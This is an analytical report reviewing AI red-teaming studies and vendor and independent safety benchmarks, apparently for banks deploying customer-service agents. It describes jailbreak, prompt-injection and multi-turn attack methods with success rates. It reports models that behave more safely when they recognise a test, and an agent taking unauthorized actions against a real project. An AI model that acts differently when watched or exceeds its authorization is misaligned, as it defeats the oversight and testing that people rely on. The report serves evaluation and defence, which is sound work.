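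No published work seems to use capture–recapture or Good–Turing estimation to measure how much an AI red-teaming tool misses. Some work comes close. Theodoro cites VSAT, a 2026 project that uses capture–recapture to estimate how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is, but there the AI is the tester, not the target. Theodoro also cites an attempt to count labelling errors by comparing several model judges, but the intervals were too wide to improve on a simple count. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good–Turing estimation to the situations a machine-learning system may meet after launch, but not to attacks.

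Vendors could do much of this with data they already have, by grouping findings by underlying weakness and reporting how many weaknesses were found once and how many twice. Until they do, a tool's results can support little more than the statement in *CART* (2026), which introduces an adaptive testing tool. *CART* says that its results describe what the tests discovered and "do not estimate failure rates in real deployment".

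### Do people find what automation misses?

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, report that automated attacks succeed more often than manual ones. All of them worked at Dreadnode, which sells automated red teaming, and the data came from the company's platform, where people practise attacking language models. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least part of the work on it, and 47.6% of the time when they worked only by hand.

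More than half of the "automated" cases mixed automated and manual work. Users who relied entirely on automation solved 76.9% of their challenges, and those who mixed the two solved 63.1%. The users also chose their own methods, and people who can write an attack script are probably more skilled or more determined than average. The researchers labelled any session with over 1,000 requests as automated, so part of automation's advantage may come from trying for longer. The comparison is probably also biased in favour of manual work, because someone who solves an easy challenge by hand in ten minutes has no reason to automate it.

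Every challenge had a known goal and a solution that the platform could check. The study therefore shows who is better at reaching a set goal, but they may not be better at noticing a weakness that nobody had thought of.

Wei and colleagues come closer to measuring discovery. With the same number of queries, their tool found 47 weaknesses in the OpenAI model and human experts found 12. However, the tool chose which prompts to develop further using feedback from the same vulnerability detector that scored the results. This could have favoured the tool, although the researchers describe all 47 weaknesses as validated.

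*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security products, ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated situations. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to break every type of rule tested. Attacks hidden in documents and other outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

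OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor the competition, and their models were among the targets. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which should have limited any favouritism in the attacks. Gray Swan still has an interest in showing that agents are easy to break.

The 62,000 successes came from a smaller number of weaknesses. Part of the prize money depended on the number of successful attacks, which rewarded people for reusing whatever worked. The researchers found clusters of nearly identical attacks that succeeded across several models and at least five types of rule-breaking. One attack, with small changes, worked on 58% of the behaviours tested on one of Google's models. The competition also had no separate automated entry, so it can't show whether people found weaknesses that software would have missed.

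The attacks found in Gray Swan's competitions also become known after a competition ends. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the report on a later competition, says participating developers received all the successful attacks on their own models. This helps them fix the models, but adaptive attackers often defeat defences that pass static tests.

According to Srivastava and colleagues, the eight lessons in Microsoft's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* include that automation increases coverage and that human oversight remains indispensable. This advice is plausible, but it is based on Microsoft's experience testing real products, not on a controlled comparison. Microsoft also sells AI products and develops PyRIT, an automated testing tool, so it has an interest in the products' reputation and in the use of such tools.

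This evidence doesn't settle whether people or software find more of the weaknesses in a deployed system, and the models that run automated attacks have improved a great deal since early 2025. A bank could learn more by having people and a tool separately attack the same copy of its agent. The weaknesses that only the people found would show directly what the tool missed, and the overlap between their findings would give a better estimate of the total number of weaknesses than the overlap between two tools that share a library.

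### Systems that recognize a test

All these estimates assume that the agent behaves in the test as it does with customers. A language model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as a customer named Test User, an account with no history or a well-known attack prompt. If it then behaves more carefully, the test will make it look safer than it is.

Suppose the bank's agent breaks a rule in 10% of attacks when it doesn't recognize a test and in 1% when it does. If it recognizes 80% of the test attacks, the measured success rate will be

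0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

A real attacker who gives no sign of being a tester would succeed 10% of the time. Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of 2.8%. Kaur makes a similar point about combining several kinds of test. If the model changes its behaviour whenever it recognizes any of them, they share the same flaw and together provide less evidence than their number suggests.

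An agent with a planted weakness, such as a missing refund rule, will probably break that rule whether or not it recognizes the test. The tool may therefore have a high detection rate on planted weaknesses and still miss the ones the agent shows only to real customers.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed the July test in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions against a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether the newer models are safer or just behaved better because they recognized the test.

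Recognizing a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour, because the model may attack a target it assumes is imaginary. The institute tested whether this explained Mythos 5's attacks by telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate didn't fall, so a belief that nobody could get hurt probably wasn't the main reason for the attacks.

A bank can make its test harder for the agent to recognize by giving fictitious customers ordinary names and believable account histories, and by mixing attacks with routine requests. It can then compare the attack success rate in this version with the rate in an obvious test. If the rate is higher in the realistic version, the obvious test probably understated the agent's vulnerability. Equal rates are inconclusive, because the agent may have recognized both as tests.

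## Safety benchmarks published by vendors

A bank that hasn't built its agent yet can't test it, so it may start by comparing models on published scores. Several security companies rank models by how well they resist attack, and model developers publish their own figures. The scores are free, but none of them covers the bank's refund rules, and outsiders can check very little of the work behind them.

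### F5's two scores

F5, which sells software for delivering and securing web applications, acquired the leading vendor safety benchmark when it bought the testing vendor CalypsoAI in 2025. According to F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025), the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) measures how well a model resists common jailbreaks and prompt injections. The Agentic Resistance Score (ARS) measures how well it resists multi-step attacks by AI agents. Both run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as the CASI leader in August 2026, with 98.01, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini as the ARS leader, with 92.33.

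Both scores rate models, not the applications companies build with them. CalypsoAI (2025) said that the leaderboard did not account for specific applications, and offered its paid red-teaming product to anyone who wanted to test one.

F5 adds more than 10,000 attack prompts a month, and AI agents now write them. F5's *CASI Leaderboard* (2025) describes August 2025, the first month in which agents did all the work. The agents reviewed over 3,000 publications, identified 300 possible attacks and proposed 20 to the human researchers for approval. They then wrote 10,000 prompts, adjusting them to find what worked best against various models, which could put those models at a disadvantage.

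CASI is not an attack success rate. F5 objects that a plain success rate treats all attacks as equal, as if breaking a bicycle lock were as serious as stealing nuclear launch codes. CASI therefore takes three things into account:

- severity, the harm a successful attack could do
- complexity, how sophisticated the attack is
- the "defensive breaking point", the easiest way to break the model and the computing power it takes

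CalypsoAI gives the example of two models with the same attack success rate, one of which fails under simple requests and the other only under elaborate attacks. The second is more secure, but the success rate alone doesn't show this. For a bank, an agent that refunds anyone who asks is worse than one that only an expert can manipulate. But an elaborate attack is no longer difficult once somebody publishes a script for it. Severity and attack complexity can also conflict, and it is unclear from F5's explanation whether one severe failure under a complex attack lowers a model's score more than ten mild failures under simple ones.

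ARS has three parts as well. Required sophistication is how ingenious an attacker has to be, defensive endurance is how long the system holds out, and counter-intelligence is whether failed attacks give away useful information. Counter-intelligence is a sensible addition because most success rates leave it out. If the bank's agent refuses a refund but mentions that a human checks anything above $500, the attacker learns that a request for $499 would avoid human review.

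A weak model can do well on these scores. Microsoft's Phi-4 ranked seventh on ARS in August 2026, though it scored only 4.9% on F5 Labs' measure of general ability. F5 Labs has suggested that some small models resist complex jailbreaks because they can't follow them. A model that is safe for this reason would be of little use to a bank.

A CASI score is easy to misread as the percentage of attacks a model withstands. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 92.54 in July 2026. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) reports on an outside study in which an attack that hides harmful requests in short stories succeeded against the same model 35% of the time. F5 Labs counts the study as evidence for CASI because the models that resisted best were also at the top of its leaderboard. The study does support CASI's ranking of the models, at least for this kind of attack, but it doesn't show that a model scoring in the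 nineties will rarely fail.

### What an outsider can recompute

F5's leaderboard has two more columns, and an outsider can work out both from the published numbers. In all ten rows of the August 2026 CASI table, the "risk-to-performance ratio" equals

(0.6 × CASI + 0.4 × average performance) ÷ 100.

For Claude Opus 5, this gives (0.6 × 94.68 + 0.4 × 56.30) ÷ 100 = 0.79, which matches the published figure. Despite its name, the column is a weighted average of security and general ability.

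"Cost of security" is the model's price divided by its CASI score as a fraction. Working backwards gives round prices of 60 for Claude Fable 5, 30 for Opus 5 and 6 for Haiku 4.5, apparently in dollars per million tokens. In June 2026, however, F5 Labs (2026) described this column as the computing power and refusals a model expends to stay within its guardrails, and reported as a finding that the models with the lowest CASI scores had the highest costs. The formula nearly guarantees this, because at any given price a lower score produces a higher cost. Two versions of xAI's Grok 4.20 both work out to a price of 8, but their CASI scores of 9.18 and 51.95 gave them costs of 87.15 and 15.40.

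Nobody outside F5 can recompute CASI or ARS scores. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS AI Leaderboards*, which describes its public data, explains the five published measures and outlines the weighting. An outsider would also need the prompts, replies, judge's verdicts and weights to check a score.

CalypsoAI gave customers of its red-teaming product more detail than it published, including the kinds of attack that worked on each model. The public leaderboard has listed only the top ten models since April 2025. F5 Labs tested 55 models in July 2026, so a bank using one of the other 45 could find public information about its model's result only if the monthly commentary mentioned it.

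### When the test changes every month

New prompts stop developers from preparing for the test, but they also make it hard to tell whether a change in score, sometimes a very large one, comes from the model or the test.

| Model | Earlier CASI score | Later CASI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 72.76 in February 2025 | 18.73 in March 2025 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 94.25 in February 2025 | 76.20 in December 2025 |
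| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 46.58 in July 2026 | 74.65 in August 2026 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 16.25 in July 2026 | 70.28 in August 2026 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was already an old model in early 2025, and OpenAI is unlikely to have suddenly made it much worse. The scores of three other models, one from OpenAI and two from Google, fell by 43 to 49 points in the same month, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost just over one point. A harder test would explain this better than three or four separate changes to the models. Because the drops were so uneven, a reader can't correct for the new prompts by adding the average drop back to every score.

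Phi-4 is a useful check because Microsoft has published its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and these didn't change. Its score still fell by 18 points in ten months. CalypsoAI conceded in April 2025 that its improved attacks might partly explain a fall in average scores. A month later, after another fall, it concluded that developers were favouring performance over security. Phi-4's decline suggests that CalypsoAI should have given more weight to the effect of its improved attacks.

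Scores can rise because the test, or the way it is run, has changed. All six models that appear in both the July and August 2026 tables rose, by between 4.5 and 15.6 points. GLM-5.2 and Grok 4.3, which were outside the top ten, rose by 28 and 54 points, according to F5 Labs (2026). F5's *The authority trap* (2026) warns that a provider can change its filters or system prompt without renaming the model, which might account for Grok's rise. That explanation fits GLM-5.2 less well because its weights are public, and six different companies made these eight models. An easier test, or some change in how F5 ran it, seems more likely than six companies improving their safeguards in the same month.

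ARS seems to have the opposite problem. Phi-4 scored exactly 87.34 in twelve consecutive monthly tables, from July 2025 to June 2026, even though F5 Labs (2026) announced in February 2026 that a new attack now contributed to both scores. Attackers that adapt to each reply are unlikely to produce the same result to two decimal places twelve times, so F5 probably carried an old result forward. If so, the tables compare new models with old ones that faced different attacks.

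The archive has errors too. The CASI table for February 2026 is identical to the one for April. The February table doesn't include MiniMax M2, although F5 Labs said in its commentary that month that the model had just entered the top ten. A bank that relies on a score should therefore save a copy of the table and record its date. F5 describes the scores as comparative and "not permanent safety certifications".

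F5 could make the scores easier to compare over time by running a fixed set of old attacks each month and reporting those results separately. It could also retest the same downloaded copy of a model such as Phi-4 on its own computers each month. If Phi-4's score fell by ten points, readers would know that the test had become harder.

### Cisco's report on 15 proprietary models

Cisco's 2026 report gives attack success rates without combining them into an index. Besides sending single messages, Conley and Chang ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 15 models. In these attacks, the attacker could respond to the model's replies. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and newer ones have since replaced several of them.

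The report mainly criticizes widely used safety benchmarks, including HarmBench, for sending one prompt and judging one reply. Real attackers try again by rewording a refused request, splitting it into harmless-looking parts or building up to it slowly. Conley and Chang found that a model's success rate in a single-prompt test poorly predicted its rate in a test with repeated attempts.

| Model | Single-message attack success rate | Multi-turn attack success rate |
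|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The gap exceeded 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models. Conley and Chang recommend that a person review any such model before a company deploys it.

Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a better score may show only that the developer has built a more capable model. Tests in which the attacker adapts seem less affected by this problem.

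The criticism of single-message tests is convincing, but the gaps between single-message and multi-turn scores don't isolate the effect of extra turns. All three Amazon models did better in the multi-turn test, by 26 to 35 points, which would be odd if the two tests had the same goals and the second only gave the attacker more chances. The report sorts the two sets of attacks into different categories, so the goals probably differed too.

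The multi-turn rates are also less precise than they look. The 6,986 attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model, and attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. The margin of error on GPT-5.4's 24.68% is therefore between about 4 and 9 percentage points. An error of that size wouldn't change the broad picture for Gemini 3 Pro, but the order of the seven models between 11% and 17% could easily be due to chance.

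Cisco's researchers chose the prompts partly for their high success rate, so the figures don't estimate how often real attacks succeed. The report takes its verdicts from an existing Cisco dataset and doesn't explain how much of the judging was done by people. It tests models without system prompts or filters, and Conley and Chang acknowledge that the results don't describe finished products. An outsider can recalculate the gaps and rankings from the published rates, but would need the prompts and replies to check those rates.

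Cisco also runs a leaderboard that covers more models and changes as new results come in. It hosts the leaderboard under the AI Defense name, after the product it sells to protect AI systems. Conley and Chang warn that new runs can change the order of the models, so the leaderboard may not match the report.

### How the weights can decide the winner

Suppose the bank wants one number per model and decides to average Cisco's two success rates. If w is the weight on the single-message test, the combined rate is

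w × single-message rate + (1 − w) × multi-turn rate.

When the single-message and multi-turn tests have equal weight, GPT-5.4 has a combined rate of 13.7% and Nova 2 Lite has 21.0%, so GPT-5.4 looks safer. If the bank gives the multi-turn test 80% of the weight, the rates are 20.3% for GPT-5.4 and 13.1% for Nova 2 Lite, which reverses the ranking without any new testing. The two models tie when the single-message test gets about 35% of the weight.

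A benchmark can reasonably give more weight to single messages or to long conversations. A bank whose agent answers one email at a time might care most about single messages, while one whose customers can argue with the agent for an hour should probably care more about long conversations. A publisher has to choose one set of weights for all its readers, and if it chooses after seeing the results, it can pick weights that put the system it prefers first.

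F5's risk-to-performance column shows how the choice of weights can affect a ranking. With 60% of the weight on CASI, Claude Opus 5 scores 0.79 and Claude Sonnet 5 scores 0.75, even though Sonnet 5 has the higher CASI score. The order would reverse if CASI had more than about 83% of the weight. Readers can calculate this because F5 publishes both components, but they can't calculate how the weights on severity and complexity affect CASI itself.

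### RiskRubric

The weighting problem is wider for RiskRubric because it rates publicly available models on much more than attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs it with Haize Labs, Harmonic and Noma, three companies that sell AI testing or security products. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025), RiskRubric scores each model daily on transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. The scoring is automated, with some checking by experts.

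A benchmark with six scores could help a bank draw up a shortlist, especially because a security test wouldn't reveal that a supplier handles data carelessly. But a supplier's good reputation doesn't protect its model from fraudsters, and averaging the six scores could let clear documentation make up for weak security. The bank would do better to look at the security score separately and find out which attacks it includes and how often they are run, because a score that is updated daily may still include old test results.

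### Developers' own figures

With each major release, model developers usually publish a system card that describes the model's abilities, tests and known risks. Developers know their models best and can test them before anyone else, but each developer chooses its own attacks, judge and number of attempts. A 1% jailbreak rate from Anthropic and a 1% rate from OpenAI, Google or xAI could therefore come from very different tests, and the bank can't compare them unless the conditions for comparing success rates hold.

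The figures for Claude Fable 5 show how easily this can mislead, even for a single model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered restrictions on access to the model after Amazon researchers got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic suspended the model for all users and restored it in July with a new filter. According to Anthropic, as reported by F5 Labs, the filter blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of tests. F5 gave the revised model a CASI score of 98.01. Franco's two methods, described earlier, succeeded in 2.72% of attempts.

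The three numbers measure different things, though all could be read as meaning that attacks fail 97% to 99% of the time. Anthropic's figure covers one known technique, and the filter that achieves it also flags some legitimate coding requests. Franco's covers thousands of harmful requests, and F5's is not a percentage of attacks.

Conley and Chang would like model cards to report single-message and multi-turn success rates separately and break them down by the attacker's strategy. They also want developers to explain how settings such as reasoning modes affect safety. They consider Anthropic's public Risk Reports a step in this direction, but note that the reports focus on catastrophic capabilities. Until developers agree on a common test, their figures are most useful for comparing a company's new model with its previous one, provided the company ran the same test on both.

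### The case for vendor benchmarks

The vendors' strongest argument for private benchmarks is that public attacks become less effective over time. In July 2025 CalypsoAI reported declining success rates for Crescendo, an attack Microsoft had described publicly in early 2024. Two of CalypsoAI's own attacks, FRAME and Trolley, still succeeded far more often. CalypsoAI suspected that developers were "teaching to the test" by blocking named attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. Although CalypsoAI was evaluating its own attacks, Young's guardrail study, described earlier, found a similar gap between public and newly written prompts. A private set of attacks that changes every month is much harder to prepare for.

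Vendors also test new models quickly. F5 added 16 models in August 2026, and a bank choosing between models released that summer couldn't have waited for an academic paper. Cisco and RiskRubric update their rankings too, but few bodies without a security product to sell seem to retest dozens of models every month. The work is expensive, and F5 can spread the cost because it also sells the tool it uses, F5's AI Red Team, although its incentives are a separate question.

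Customers also give vendors some idea of what companies use. F5 concentrates on popular models and those its customers deploy. CalypsoAI found in 2025 that models that looked secure on their own could become vulnerable inside a larger system. When it connected models to a document store, it extracted sensitive personal information from every model it tested.

These are good reasons to keep current attacks private, but they don't apply to old ones. Once F5 has stopped using a month's prompts, it could publish them with the replies and verdicts, leaving out the most dangerous material. It could also publish the weights behind both scores. Outsiders could then recompute past rankings without helping anyone prepare for future tests.

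## Benchmarks run by outside bodies, and how vendor results compare

Some organisations that sell neither models nor guardrails also publish safety scores. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the AILuminate benchmark, and FAR.AI, a research organisation, runs the AI Security Leaderboard. A bank could use their results to check a vendor's ranking, provided the vendor and the outside organisation tested the same model and measured roughly the same thing.

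### AILuminate

AILuminate measures how often a general-purpose chat model gives harmful answers to undisguised requests. MLCommons has written over 24,000 prompts per language in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, hate and privacy. The specialized advice category, which covers unqualified financial guidance, is probably the closest to a bank's concerns. The prompts imitate both naive users and users who know the subject. Each test is one prompt and one reply.

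MLCommons publishes half of the prompts for practice and keeps the other 12,000 private for the official test. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), the companies whose models MLCommons graded at launch saw neither the test prompts nor the judge in advance. This secrecy makes it hard to train a model on the answers, but a developer can still practise on the public half, which follows the same design. A model might therefore do better on the private half than on requests from real customers.

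MLCommons uses a group of safety models that it tuned to judge whether replies are harmful. It then converts the share of harmful replies into a grade, mostly by comparing it with the share from a reference system.

| Grade | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Very Good | Less than half |
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of all replies |

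"Good" therefore means about as safe as the reference system. If the reference system gives harmful replies to 2% of the prompts, a Good model does so for 1% to 3%, but if the reference fails on 10%, a Good model may fail on 15%. The top grade, Excellent, also requires a nearly perfect judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 500 would give a perfectly safe model a score of 0.2%, which is too high for Excellent.

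In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), MLCommons' founder describes AILuminate as a measure of AI product safety. AILuminate wasn't built to measure resistance to a determined attacker, and it doesn't test agents that use tools. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists a separate group working on a standard for agents.

### The jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons released a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, v0.5, in October 2025. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, put 1,200 of the public practice prompts to 39 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They then disguised the same prompts with known jailbreaks and tried again. The main result is the "resilience gap", the fall in the share of harmless replies. On average it was

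79.9% − 60.1% ≈ 19.8 percentage points.

Of the 39 models, 29 fell by one grade, six fell by two, and four kept their grade. In a smaller test of five models that also accept images, the average fall was 25.3 points.

These results can't help a buyer choose a model because MLCommons removed the models' names, as its policy requires for benchmarks in development. The grades are also more generous than they sound. MLCommons' public results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, puts the boundaries between grades at 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which implies that the reference system gave harmful replies about 15.4% of the time. A model could therefore be graded Good even if the judge flagged more than a fifth of its replies.

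The judge made many mistakes. On replies to disguised prompts, it missed 17.1% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the harmless ones. It was still the best of five candidates. The correction for judge errors described earlier shows how much this could matter. The judge flagged 39.9% of replies under attack, so the estimated true share is

(39.9% − 29.7%) ÷ (82.9% − 29.7%) ≈ 19%.

The judge flagged 20.1% of replies before the attacks. If it judged them all correctly, the jailbreaks had almost no effect on average. It probably made some mistakes, in which case the true share of harmful replies before the attacks was lower and the jailbreaks caused at least part of the resilience gap. The published error rates can't apply to these earlier replies, because a judge that wrongly flags 29.7% of harmless replies would have flagged more than 20.1%. The judge therefore seems to have been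 less accurate on the disguised prompts, and its errors account for some of the gap.

The choice of attacks also affects the result. MLCommons gave each type of jailbreak equal weight. Two types had a large effect and one had almost none, so adding more weak attacks would have made every model look safer.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge the judge's errors but argue that its signal was stable enough for broad grades. MLCommons warns that the error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contrasts the good AILuminate ratings of several frontier models with a fall in safety under attack "across all models tested". The jailbreak test covered only open-weight models, so the two findings may concern different models.

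### What happened to version 1.0

In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the MLCommons consortium promised v1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, with a more accurate judge, more languages and a public leaderboard. In February 2026 it published a v0.7 paper without scores, stressing that this was "not a Benchmark release" (MLCommons, 2026).

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that their results couldn't support "strong or stable claims about system robustness", mainly because nobody had measured the judge's reliability separately for each kind of attack. They worked instead on a classification that puts every attack in exactly one category according to how it works. Future releases could then report the judge's errors and the models' failures for each category, and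 an auditor could see which attacks the benchmark left out.

Withholding the scores was probably right, because the judge's errors could have changed the v0.5 results substantially. The 2026 paper *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* describes the next version. In June 2026, however, MLCommons' benchmark page still listed only the v0.5 draft, and no v1.0 grades seem to be public for the commercial models that F5, Cisco and FAR.AI have ranked.

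### Who funds and staffs MLCommons' work

MLCommons is a non-profit with the US tax status of a trade association, and its board members come from universities and from small and large companies. Volunteers in open working groups make most of the design decisions, such as which hazards to include, while MLCommons' contractors handle the infrastructure. Outside suppliers also contribute, including the data company Toloka, which says it had six weeks to deliver a set of prompts for AILuminate.

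Many of the volunteers work for companies that build or supply AI. The v0.5 paper's lead author works at the chip maker Qualcomm, and other authors work at Google, Google DeepMind, Amazon and NVIDIA. The v0.7 paper's lead author works at the University of Warwick and the Alan Turing Institute, but the contributors include employees of Meta, Microsoft and Intel. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, is a partner, and two of its staff are core authors.

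In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a related project, the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The programme would let developers practise on private benchmarks before an official test, and would condense the results into a risk label for buyers. Some of its backers develop models that it could grade.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, tests whether a single attack can reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues built the attacks from 67 components, most adapted from public sources. Software combined the components at random to make 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for another 500.

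The researchers used language models to generate 360 harmful requests and then checked the results. Each of five areas has 72 requests: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

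| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

A round two weeks earlier also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. The difference between the two pairs of models is too large to be due to chance, even though many of the attacks share components and so aren't independent.

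Of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5, 77% were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Both searches found the same weak areas, which suggests that the expert mainly made attacks on known weak points more effective.

FAR.AI also turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if none of these attacks, or others that cheap automated searches can find, reliably produces dangerous help. Other developers already use the necessary defences, so a failure suggests that better engineering would have prevented it. Passing shows much less, because the standard leaves out many kinds of attack and harm. A bank could reasonably ask the supplier of a failing model for an explanation, but it would learn nothing about false refunds from the test, because FAR.AI used a plain chat connection with no bank policies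 or payment tools.

### How FAR.AI estimates the cost of an attack

Timm and colleagues calculated the figures of $58 and $278 by dividing what they spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This implies they spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If many of a model's jailbreaks are minor variations on one idea, the average makes the model look cheaper to break, even though an attacker needs only one that works.

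A second estimate deals with this. It imagines an attacker who tries each candidate on a few requests, drops the weak ones, confirms a promising one on about a hundred requests and stops at the first success. Roughly,

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate,

with a correction for near-duplicates. By this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the area, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges leave out biology, where the random search found none for either model.

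The two estimates rank the models in the same order but differ on their weak points. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber, its cheapest area. Cyber is the most expensive of the four areas in which Grok 4.5 failed under the second method. The announcement also overstates one result when it says $58 was enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested", since neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

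The $14,000 figure is a lower bound for models that FAR.AI didn't manage to break. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or one in 333, by the rule of three. FAR.AI uses the same reasoning to calculate the least an attacker should expect to spend, about $14,200. It gives that figure for every model and area in which it found no universal attack, even though the models are priced differently, so it looks more like a common ceiling than a separate estimate for each model. It is also an expected cost, and a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try.

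All these prices apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

### What the leaderboard could have missed

FAR.AI's judge misses 23.6% of successful attacks, which makes the 75% threshold for a universal attack harder to reach. At the average error rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to record 75%. One that worked on 90% would score about 69% and not count as universal.

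The problem is worst in biology, where the judge missed a third of the successful attacks. At that rate, even an attack that always worked would score only 67%. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because ten of the expert's attacks counted as universal in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal attacks on the newer models is weak evidence that their biological safeguards are strong.

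The evidence for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models has a different gap. The 600-reply check of the judge included 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and human reviewers found no successful attacks among them after a second review. This supports the view that successes are rare on these models, but it also means that the check couldn't measure how often the judge misses one. The check didn't include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge is an OpenAI model, though nothing in the results suggests that it favoured OpenAI's models.

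Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks because running them against every request would have been too expensive. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The gap between the top and bottom models might therefore be smaller against an adaptive attacker. Adaptive attacks might also reveal a difference between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both scored zero in this test.

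FAR.AI describes itself as an independent research non-profit. In the announcement and the report's acknowledgements, it names no funder and mentions no paid work for the developers it ranks, so its independence from them remains an open question. The report does draw on FAR.AI's experience red teaming frontier models, and FAR.AI gave frontier companies an unredacted copy before publication so they could correct factual errors.

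### Newer models and other outside tests

FAR.AI plans to add major new models as they appear, but its July results don't cover the models that Google and OpenAI released in the autumn. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers them. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it puts the chance of getting past the safeguards in a single attempt at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. The chemical figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is 1.4%. These numbers can't show whether Google has closed the gap that FAR.AI found, because Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt succeeds, while FAR.AI counts attacks that work repeatedly. Gray Swan also sells AI security products, so its tracker is another vendor benchmark, though a broad one, with reports on 78 models.

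Companies can buy many models besides the four flagships. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China, and reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. A public jailbreak written for the previous version still worked unchanged. A bank that chose an open model for its low price would need to supply most of the protection itself.

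None of these attack tests measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attacks. This balance matters to a bank because its customers will mostly be asking about real purchases.

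Government tests are harder to compare with these scores. Timm and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that the models are highly capable at cyberattacks. Those evaluations measure what a model can do, while FAR.AI measures whether its safeguards stop people from using it to do harm. A model's capability doesn't determine how strong its safeguards are. The institute's later test of Mythos 5, described earlier, revealed a different problem, in which an agent took unauthorized actions that nobody had asked for.

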